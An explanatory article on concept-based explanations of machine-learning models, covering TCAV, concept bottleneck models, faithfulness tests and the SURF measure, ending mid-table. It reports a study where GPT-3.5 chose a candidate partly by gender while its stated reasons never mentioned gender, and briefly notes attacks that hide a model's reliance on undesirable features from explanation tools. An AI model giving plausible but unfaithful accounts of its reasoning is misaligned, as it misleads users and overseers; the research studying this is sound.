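# Concept-based explanations: whether they give a model's real reasons, and whether others can reuse them

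## What is a concept-based explanation, and what is claimed for it?

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's decision in terms of concepts and how much each one mattered. A concept here is a property that is meaningful to people, such as "striped" or "has a fever", and that an input can have or lack. The approach is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, and researchers have also applied the approach to medical scans and to the written answers of language models.

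Definitions of "concept" vary somewhat. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work up to July 2023, also applies the term to clusters of similar images, characteristic parts of training images, and phrases from a written description of a class, because even these are more abstract than single pixels.

### Layers, activations and class scores

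A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record the strength of each colour at each pixel. An image classifier runs those numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its activations. A layer may have hundreds or thousands of activations, and in an ordinary network nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them.

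The last layer produces one number per class (one per bird species, say). This is the class score, or logit. It can take any value, positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function to the logits $y_1, y_2, \ldots$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Three species with logits of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.0 get probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, so only the gaps between logits affect the decision.

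These numbers don't much help a person who asks why the model chose one species over another. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) represent a model's state in a space $E_m$, whose axes are pixels and activations, and human thinking in another space, $E_h$, whose axes are concepts. They define an interpretation as a function $g: E_m \to E_h$ that translates from the first to the second. They acknowledge that the translation may miss some of what the model does and will never cover every concept people have.

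### Where the model looked, and what it found there

An older and still common kind of explanation for an image classification is a heatmap (also "saliency map" or "attribution map"), which gives every pixel an importance score and colours the picture accordingly. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what a heatmap leaves out. A classifier identified a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, and the heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the stripe mattered for its colour, its shape or both, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. The focus on the head also explained little, because this model's heatmaps highlighted the head or upper body of almost any bird.

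Achtibat and colleagues then split the heatmap into parts, one for each of the internal channels that contributed most to the prediction. For each channel, they collected other images in which it had mattered, and from these they named the channels "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" and "elongated dots and stripes". The dotted texture was the most relevant to this prediction, which few people would have guessed from a heatmap that highlighted the head. They acknowledge that the names rest on their own subjective reading of the example images, and much of the trouble with concept explanations starts with this subjectivity.

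A second limit of heatmaps is that each one covers only one picture. Kim and colleagues give the example of cat pictures. If the ears are brighter in one picture's map than in another's, it is hard to say how much ears matter to the class "cat" in general. Nine years later, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint when introducing its own method, observing that pixel importance is hard to link to meaningful concepts and that this limits both interpretability and trustworthiness.

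### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier assigns a photograph to some species, and that the explanation consists of two concepts. The concept "yellow belly" has a score of 0.9, meaning that the model finds it clearly present, and a weight of 2.0 for this species. The concept "black crown" has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 1.5. Multiply and add:

$$0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0$$

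The yellow belly contributes 1.8 of the class score of 3.0. The explanation is testable because it also implies predictions about cases nobody has tried yet. Without the yellow belly, the score should fall to 1.2, and a rival species with a score of 2.5 would then win.

Real systems have this form, with more terms. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained and tested a classifier on 11,788 bird photographs. The classifier predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, describing features such as wing colour and beak shape, and then chooses among 200 species through a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum like the one above for each species. The layer has 22,400 weights in all. The full explanation of one species' score is a sum of 112 products, though in practice a reader will look at the largest few.

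The methods for producing such a list fall into five families. In the first, a researcher chooses a concept and tests for it. Kim and colleagues gather example images of the concept, find a direction in the space of activations that separates them from random images (a concept direction, or concept activation vector), and measure how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. The second family finds directions automatically, without concepts labelled beforehand, and people then work out what the directions stand for. The third builds the concepts into the model. An example is the concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues, which first predicts named concepts and then uses only those predictions to produce its output. The fourth takes the concepts from a language model's own written explanation of its answer, such as a job candidate's age or skills. The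 fifth looks inside language models for features, which are the directions a sparse autoencoder learns when it rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large set.

### The claim in four links

Advocates want more from all this than an account that reads more easily than a heatmap. Poeta and colleagues write that concept explanations resemble the way people reason, and that they help users to detect a model's biases and improve it. *Cause and Effect* (2021), a proposal for hierarchical concept explanations, adds that explanations can serve to extract the knowledge that a black-box model has gained. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) raises the most ambitious version as an open question: could concepts convey knowledge from a model of superhuman performance to people? Put together, the case for concept explanations is a chain:

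1. The explanation is faithful: it represents accurately what the model computes to reach its decision.
2. The reader understands it.
3. The reader's trust then follows the model's real merits, so that people rely on the model where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong.
4. The reader can apply the reasoning elsewhere, to new cases and without the model. This is reuse.

Most links in the chain do not establish the next, and the best-known gap is between the first two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which is true of the model, from a plausible one, which convinces people whether or not it is true of the model. Their example is a system with an added text generator that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. The generator will become good at producing explanations that sound human, but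 nothing in its training ties them to the reasons for the model's decision. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case of all, for instance when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills (85% of the time) and age (62%), but never gender. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. If the stated reasons had been the real ones, the younger candidate, now a man, should still have won. Instead, the model chose the woman 70% of the time, again without mentioning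 gender. A reader could understand these explanations and still be wrong about why the model made its choice.

An explanation can just as easily be faithful without being understandable. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that the most faithful explanation of a model is the model itself. A printout of all its weights would be complete, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the model.

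Well-placed trust does not require faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept the right answers and question the wrong ones, and their performance improves. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The example is artificial, but it shows why better decisions by users in any study are evidence that an explanation is useful, not that it is true of the model.

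Neither faithfulness nor reusability guarantees the other. If birds of the species really do have yellow bellies and black crowns, a birdwatcher can learn that rule and use it in the field, even if the classifier relied on the kind of branch the birds sit on. A faithful and clear explanation might reveal that the classifier relies on a photographer's watermark, which would be very useful for deciding whether to trust the classifier but useless for telling birds apart.

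The one real dependence left is that people have to understand an explanation before they can apply it or let its content guide their trust, though another model might reuse an explanation that no person understands. An explanation has to be faithful when someone treats it as evidence of how the model decides, as the judge does. A study can therefore show that people learned something from an explanation without testing the first link, and proof of the first link is not evidence for the fourth.

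### Three tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't check the first link, because it measures only plausibility. They also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they suggest grading faithfulness by degree instead of treating it as all or nothing. Three separate things can each be true of the bird explanation to some degree.

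**Right label.** The score tracks the concept it is named after. A "yellow belly" score should be high for birds with yellow bellies and low for other birds. If it rises just as readily for yellow leaves in the background, "yellow belly" is the wrong name for it, however much the score affects the model's prediction.

A concept is in **real use** when the model's output depends on it. An intervention tests this by setting the concept to a chosen value and observing what changes. It can be made inside the model, by changing the concept's score from 0.9 to 0, or in the input, by recolouring the belly in the photograph. The two can give different results. In the bird example, setting the score to 0 lowers the class score by 1.8 as a matter of arithmetic, but if the concept's score depended on the leaves, recolouring the belly would change nothing. Koh and colleagues state that they intervene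 on the predicted concept within the model, not on the concept in reality.

**Completeness** is the claim that the listed concepts together account for the output. Testing it requires a surrogate, a simple function that computes an output from the explanation alone, which can then be compared with the model's output. In the example, the surrogate is the weighted sum, which is 3.0. If the model's logit is also 3.0, the list is complete for that photograph. If the logit is 5.0, something unlisted contributed the other 2.0. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate must stay simple, because it represents the mental arithmetic a reader would do, and that it should match the model on every class, not just the predicted one.

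An explanation that passes one test may still fail the others. For example, a score can track belly colour perfectly even if the model does not use belly colour in its decisions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that even meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions. Suppose the concepts are random weighted sums of the activations. If the activations vary in only $m$ independent ways and there are at least $m$ such sums, a final classifier can in effect solve for the original activations and make exactly the same decisions as the original model. Someone could label these sums with bird terms, and the explanation would be complete even though every label was wrong.

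The distinction also resolves an apparent disagreement about models that contain their own explanation. Kumar and Ahuja say that merging explanation and model removes the need to check faithfulness, while Jacovi and Goldberg say that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification. Kumar and Ahuja have a point about completeness, because a bottleneck model does compute its output from its concept scores. But Jacovi and Goldberg are right that someone still has to verify whether those scores measure the concepts they are named after.

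Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for right label, real use and completeness alike. Schmalwasser and colleagues define a faithful concept score as one that matches the true concept as closely as possible, which is right label, and they note that others use the term differently. Matton and colleagues test real use by comparing how often a model's explanations mention a concept with how much changing that concept in the question changes the answer. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) also tests real use. The researchers reset high concept scores to zero, saw diagnoses get worse, and took this to affirm the faithfulness of the explanations. The result shows that the model relies on the scores, but mislabelled scores would have produced the same drop. Kumar and Ahuja use faithfulness to mean completeness. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck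 Models* (2026) combines two tests as "decision faithfulness", asking whether the top concepts suffice for the prediction and whether the prediction needs them. On bird photographs, five concepts per image were enough to keep the model's full accuracy of 76.46%. When Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) write in *FaCT* that concept explanations of already trained models are "not always faithful", a reader has to find out which failure they mean. Their remedy is a model in which one can trace each concept's contribution to the logit, which addresses real use and completeness more than labels.

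The same confusion affects other kinds of explanation. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied explanations that score or select parts of an input. They proved that any two of three established faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One measure tests whether the prediction holds when only the parts picked out by the explanation are kept. Another tests whether the prediction fails when those parts are deleted. Suppose that either a yellow belly or a black crown is enough for a classifier to make its prediction. An explanation that cites only the belly does well on the first measure but badly on the second, because the crown is still enough for the prediction after the belly is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" names a shared but incompletely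 specified requirement, and that anyone who uses a measure has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

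## Does finding a concept in a model show that the model used it?

Suppose a researcher suspects that an image classifier recognises zebras by their stripes. She can check this using TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method from Kim and colleagues. It requires no retraining, and she can choose any concept that pictures can illustrate.

### From example pictures to a score

1. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. Small sets can be enough: for one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.
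2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. She then fits a linear classifier, which separates two groups by a flat boundary, to tell the striped set's activations from the random set's.
3. The concept direction, $v$, is the normal of that boundary: an arrow of length 1 at right angles to it, pointing to the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph, she calculates how fast the zebra logit would rise if the photograph's activations moved a tiny step along $v$. This rate is the sensitivity, $S$.
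5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive.

To calculate $S$, write $a$ for a photograph's activations at the chosen layer and $h(a)$ for the zebra logit that the later layers compute from them. The gradient $\nabla h(a)$ lists how fast the logit changes with each activation, and

$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

If the layer had only two activations, a gradient of (1, −0.5) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Because this is positive, the photograph would count in favour of stripes.

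Any two sets of pictures will yield some direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh random set each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, compare the concept's scores with the scores of directions that separate one random set from another. The average score of these random directions, which they call the null, is often very close to 0.5.

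### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers. They found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had gender among its labels. The significance test also helped by rejecting "dotted", which got a high score for zebras at one layer.

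Results that match common sense are weak evidence that a model used a concept, because a method that only detected which things tend to appear together would produce many of the same results. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written in each picture. For one network the caption always named the right class, and for each of the others random words replaced a different share of the captions. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on captions should do badly.

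For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and TCAV gave the picture concept a high score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is good evidence that the networks used the concepts TCAV scored highly, since the accuracy test does not depend on TCAV. But the case was fairly easy, because a caption and a cucumber have little in common, whereas most concepts that people care about overlap.

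The researchers also showed heatmaps from these networks to 50 people, who identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The participants did not see TCAV scores, so the study did not measure how well people interpret them.

TCAV was then tested on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At grade 1, it gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so the score suggested a plausible cause of that error. A doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

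### Readable is not the same as used

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept for its prediction, which people easily confuse. They judge encoding by how accurately the linear classifier separates the two sets of activations, and use by the sensitivities.

A concept can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output, because the linear classifier that reads the concept is the researcher's and isn't part of the network. For example, a bird classifier might have two activations at some layer, one that tracks belly colour and one that tracks the kind of branch the bird sits on. The later layers compute the class score as three times the branch activation. The researcher can read belly colour from the first activation without error, which gives a concept direction of (1, 0). But the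 gradient of the class score is (0, 3), so the score's sensitivity to belly colour is 0.

TCAV handles that case correctly. But suppose the yellow-bellied birds in the example pictures mostly sit on the same kind of branch. Both activations then help to separate the two sets, and the linear classifier may learn a direction of (0.71, 0.71). If it does, the sensitivity is 3 × 0.71, or about 2.1, for every photograph. The TCAV score for "yellow belly" is then 1, even though the concept plays no part in the decision. A positive sensitivity is evidence that the network uses the direction, but the derivative can't show whether the concept is the right label for that direction.

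(The score in this example can only be 0 or 1, because the last step is a plain weighted sum and so has the same gradient for every photograph. Nicolson and colleagues leave out layers of this kind for that reason.)

In a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a concept and finding that the model uses it. Their linear classifiers recognised "striped" with over 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. But only the TCAV scores at the last of those layers indicated that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely. The scores at earlier layers did not indicate that these classes were sensitive to stripes.

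### What a count of signs leaves out

If four zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.6, 0.08, 0.01 and −5, the TCAV score is 0.75 because three of the four are positive. Stripes therefore appear to favour "zebra". But the mean sensitivity is about −1.08. The score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, so a photograph in which stripes count heavily against "zebra" has the same weight as one in which they hardly matter.

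Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a score could use the sizes as well as the signs. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) gives a "magnitude TCAV score", which is the mean. It has the opposite weakness, since one extreme photograph can outweigh many ordinary ones, so it makes sense to report both scores.

Counting signs also makes the TCAV score unstable. The concept direction is estimated from a sample of pictures, so a different sample would give a slightly different direction. Schnoor and colleagues report, partly from work by Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), that this variation shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of pictures, $N$, grows. The TCAV score does not necessarily stabilize in the same way. If a concept's true effect on a photograph is zero, more pictures bring the estimated sensitivity closer to zero, but it still lands above zero about half the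 time.

The usual remedy, which goes back to Kim and colleagues, is to compute many directions and average their scores. Schnoor and colleagues point out that when the number of pictures is fixed, splitting them into batches makes each direction noisier and pulls the average towards 0.5. For example, if the true sensitivity is one standard error above zero when a single direction uses all the pictures, the estimate will be positive 84% of the time. With five batches, each direction's estimate will be positive only 67% of the time, although the network has not changed.

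Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the pictures for one direction and replaces the hard count with a smooth one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of photographs, $S_i$ is the sensitivity for photograph $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its standard error. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and $\kappa$ sets how steeply it rises. If $\kappa = 1$ and the errors are normally distributed, each term is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive. A smaller value, $1/\sqrt{s-1}$, gives the same expected result as averaging over $s$ batches, with no larger variance.

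If every standard error in the zebra example is 0.1, the four photographs count as 1.00, 0.79, 0.54 and 0.00, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.58. The lower score better reflects that two of the sensitivities might well be zero. But the −5 still counts as 0, as −0.5 would, so the smooth score mainly corrects for uncertainty about the sign and doesn't give a strong effect more weight than a weak but certain one.

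Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn directions per setting. The original TCAV score varied most between redraws, and the version that matches batch averaging varied least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the smoothing helps little if you only want to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most.

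The same experiment also showed an error that smoothing cannot remove. An attribute such as a wing colour is more common in some species than in others, so a direction that separates all birds with the attribute from all birds without it may partly separate species. A score based on that direction can be stable and still partly measure species instead of the attribute. The researchers computed a second direction by comparing birds within each species and averaging the differences. For some combinations of attribute and species, the share of positive sensitivities differed considerably between the two directions.

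### What else a concept direction can stand for

Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of artificial images, to study this problem. Each image contains four shapes with various colours and textures, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". Because they defined the classes themselves, they knew which concepts an accurate network should use.

TCAV examines one layer at a time, and a concept's direction at one layer may have no equivalent at the next. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises what the next layer receives by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single step at the later layer can match both. Nicolson and colleagues proved that exact equivalents exist only under very restrictive conditions, and they found none in practice, even when they searched directly for the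 best-matching direction.

As a result, a concept's measured influence can change direction between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, though linear classifiers could read shapes at both with over 93% accuracy. The researchers measured how common such conflicts are with a consistency score, which is 1 if the influence has the same direction at every layer, 0.5 if it does at three layers out of four, and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less.

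They recommend testing several layers, which can expose conflicting results but doesn't resolve them. They suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept, so two conflicting results could both be right, each about a different component.

**Concepts that occur together.** The researchers trained three networks on different versions of Elements. In the first version, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The researchers compared the concept directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first network, slightly positive in the second and close to 1 in the third.

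In the second network, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition does not mention colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it was using red. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because every red shape in that version is a triangle, and a network could treat redness as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. The TCAV score alone cannot distinguish use of red from use of triangles.

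Their remedy is to check how similar related directions are before interpreting any score. Kim and colleagues had already noticed that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, give overlapping directions. They often used a relative version of TCAV, which, for example, separates stripes from dots and meshes instead of from random pictures. This comparison is sharper but narrower, since it is about whether an image looks more striped than dotted or meshed.

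If the stripes in the example pictures are always on the left, the direction can come to mean "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues confirmed this with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". Directions for stripes on the left got high scores for that class, while directions for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. For networks whose activations keep the layout of the image, they recommend mapping how much each region contributes to the direction. They also compare the scores of left-hand and right-hand directions to test whether a network treats a concept differently depending on where it appears.

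### A melanoma detector that seemed to agree with doctors

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Given one melanoma and one other lesion, the network ranked the melanoma higher 91% of the time. They tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three features of the photograph that shouldn't matter: a ruler, dark corners and dark borders.

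The results were reassuring at first. Irregular and atypical features got high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many medical concepts agreed across layers. The scores for photographic features were often not significant.

The directions behind the medical scores were unreliable. With random pictures as the contrast set, the linear classifiers recognised the medical concepts with only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Using pictures in which experts had marked the concept as absent raised this to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings then often had the most similar directions. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with everything else. This is probably because both directions had the same contrast set, so both partly meant "unlike those pictures". The TCAV scores were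 similar with either contrast set, and the researchers concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful for the medical concepts.

This failure is more troubling than an unstable score. The scores were statistically significant, fairly consistent and in line with medical knowledge, and only the checks on accuracy and similarity revealed the problem. Without those checks, a hospital could easily have taken the scores as proof that the network reasons like a doctor.

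Directions for the photographic features were more accurate, at 80–90%. Randomly flipping the example pictures improved these directions further, because it stopped a dark border from always appearing on the same side. Even so, "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another. The accuracies at the two layers differed by less than 1%, so there was no good reason to believe one result over the other.

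### Changing the pictures changes the explanation

A probe dataset is the set of concept-labelled images that a researcher uses to explain a model, and it is usually not the model's training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the model fixed and changed only the probe dataset. They explained a model that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 images from a dataset called ADE20k and once with 10,103 images from another called Pascal.

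One simple method predicts the model's answer from a weighted list of the concepts present. Its explanations changed with the dataset used to produce them. For "hockey arena", the top concepts with ADE20k included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". For "corn field", ADE20k gave field and plant, while the Pascal list included tyre and dog. Results also changed for a method that assigns concepts to individual units of the network. The two datasets gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units, and one unit was labelled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

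For TCAV, the researchers computed directions for 32 concepts with each dataset. A direction typically ranked an image with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time, so the concepts were readable. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Different directions can therefore detect the same concept accurately, and the derivative along one does not indicate the derivative along the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' content caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

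They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but admit this is hard because few large datasets have concept labels. Methods that discover concepts without labels avoid this problem.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question the idea that a model first recognises a bed and then infers a bedroom. They trained simple classifiers to predict concepts and compared them with the scene model on a precision measure that adjusts for how common each item is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts used to explain it, including toilet (39.9%) and bathtub (11.1%). A model that recognises bathrooms better than bathtubs probably doesn't rely on recognising bathtubs to identify bathrooms. This inference is suggestive at best, since a model could combine several weak signs into a strong judgement.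 The researchers propose using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, a condition they consider necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

Deliberate choices of pictures can have as much influence as innocent ones. Kim and colleagues hoped that TCAV might help to detect attacks on classifiers, because when they made a network classify random noise as zebras, the concept scores differed from those of real zebras. But an attacker can also target the explanation itself. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* deals with adversarial attacks on concept-based tools, and its title describes the kind of absurd result an attacker might want. TCAV is vulnerable to such attacks because its concept direction depends on pictures that someone has to supply. An auditor who receives TCAV scores from a company would do well to repeat the test with independently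 collected pictures.

### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how well people use explanations with different numbers of concepts. They showed ten photographs to each of 125 people recruited online. Some participants got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These participants marked which concepts were present, saw the resulting scores for four possible scenes, and chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Others saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

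| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

In the concept groups, each participant's prediction was the scene that scored highest based on their own marks. The researchers had chosen photographs for which correct marks always led to the model's answer, so a person who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Participants lost more than a third of that by misjudging what was in the picture. They outscored the group with example images by less than five percentage points, while individual results had a standard deviation of 22 to 30 points.

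Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths, knowing how often each matched the model's predictions. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest staying under 32, though they note that developers debugging a model might accept a longer list for greater accuracy.

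## Do automatically discovered concepts reproduce a model's decisions?

TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has thought of and collected pictures for. If a bird classifier relies on the kind of branch a bird sits on and no researcher thinks of branches, TCAV won't reveal it. Other methods instead search the network's activations for patterns that recur across many images.

### Finding concepts without labels

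Three well-known methods of this kind are ACE, ICE and CRAFT. According to Kumar and Ahuja, ACE cuts images into segments of several sizes, runs them through the network and clusters segments with similar activations. If most segments in a cluster show car tyres, the cluster becomes the concept "tyre".

Clustering puts each segment in one group only. ICE uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which can treat a patch of an image as a mixture of several concepts. Suppose a layer has three activations, with values of (4, 3, 3) for some patch. If one concept is the pattern (2, 1, 0) and another is (0, 1, 3), then

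$$(4, 3, 3) = 2 \times (2, 1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1, 3)$$

and the patch contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. The algorithm starts with nothing but the activations of many patches, and it searches for the patterns and amounts that come closest to reproducing them. None of these numbers may be negative, so patterns can add up, as the parts of an object do, but never cancel out. A person then looks at the patches with the largest amounts of a pattern and decides whether to call it "yellow feathers". CRAFT applies the factorisation repeatedly through the model to split concepts into sub-concepts.

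Each method also scores how important each concept is for the class. ICE uses TCAV for this. CRAFT varies the amounts of the concepts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output each concept accounts for.

The factorisation is fitted to reproduce the activations, without using the model's decision. A pattern that makes up a large part of the activations may have little effect on the class score, so researchers have to check separately whether the concepts account for the model's output. They either delete concepts and see how the output changes, or try to compute the output from the explanation.

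### Deleting concepts

If an explanation ranks concepts correctly, removing the most important ones should reduce the model's performance most. The ACE test paints the relevant pixels grey and measures accuracy. The CRAFT test sets a concept's amount to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts and records the change in the class logit.

Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Painting grey over a yellow belly in an image removes the colour but leaves the belly's outline, and it may also cover the legs. Deleting a concept inside the network has the same problem, because setting one concept to zero can also remove part of another.

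Kumar and Ahuja also object that deletion produces unrealistic inputs. A classifier trained on intact photographs has never processed a bird with a grey hole in place of its belly, and its output for such a picture can be erratic. Accuracy may therefore drop because of the hole rather than the missing belly. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanation methods relying on such inputs would miss its dependence on an undesirable feature.

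For these reasons, they leave deletion out of their own evaluation. That goes a little far, because the alternative, comparing outputs on unaltered photographs, doesn't test which concepts the model uses. If yellow bellies and a certain kind of branch always occur together in the test photographs, a formula based on bellies can match the output of a model that uses only branches. Detecting this requires an intervention such as deletion, even though deletion is a poor test.

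### Computing the decision from the explanation

The second approach leaves the photograph alone and uses a surrogate to test completeness.

ICE and a related method, ConceptSHAP, each came with such a test. Both tests use the concepts to rebuild the model's activations, then run the model's own final layer on the rebuilt activations. Kumar and Ahuja argue that this makes explanations look better than they are. No reader could rebuild thousands of activations mentally, so the tests rely on computation that the explanation leaves out. The tests also don't use the concepts' importance scores, so those scores could be completely wrong without affecting the result.

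Their alternative is called SURF, for "surrogate faithfulness". It multiplies and adds, as in the bird example:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}$$

Here $c_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the image, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance for class $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the surrogate's logit for the class. The calculation omits the constant that the model's final layer adds for each class. SURF then measures two errors across all classes.

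The **logit error** is the average absolute difference between the model's logits and the surrogate's. It can be large even when the surrogate reproduces the model's decision exactly, because adding 5 to every logit gives an error of 5 without changing the probabilities.

The **probability error** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the model gives three species probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the surrogate gives them 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Then

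$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.60-0.50| + |0.30-0.10| + |0.10-0.40|\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10+0.20+0.30) = 0.30$$

This puts 30% of the probability on the wrong species. The first species has the highest probability in both, so a test that compared only the top class would count this as a perfect match. But someone using the explanation to find out which species the model nearly chose would get the wrong answer.

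### Testing the tests

Kumar and Ahuja had no list of correct explanations against which to check a measure of completeness, so they made three explanations whose order of quality they knew. All three were for the same network, which sorts photographs into 101 classes of object. The perfect explanation copied its directions and importances from the weights of the network's final layer. The second kept the right directions but gave them random importances, and the worst had random directions and random importances. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation the best score and the fully random one the worst.

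| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's test: top-class agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's test: top-class agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF: top-class agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF: probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

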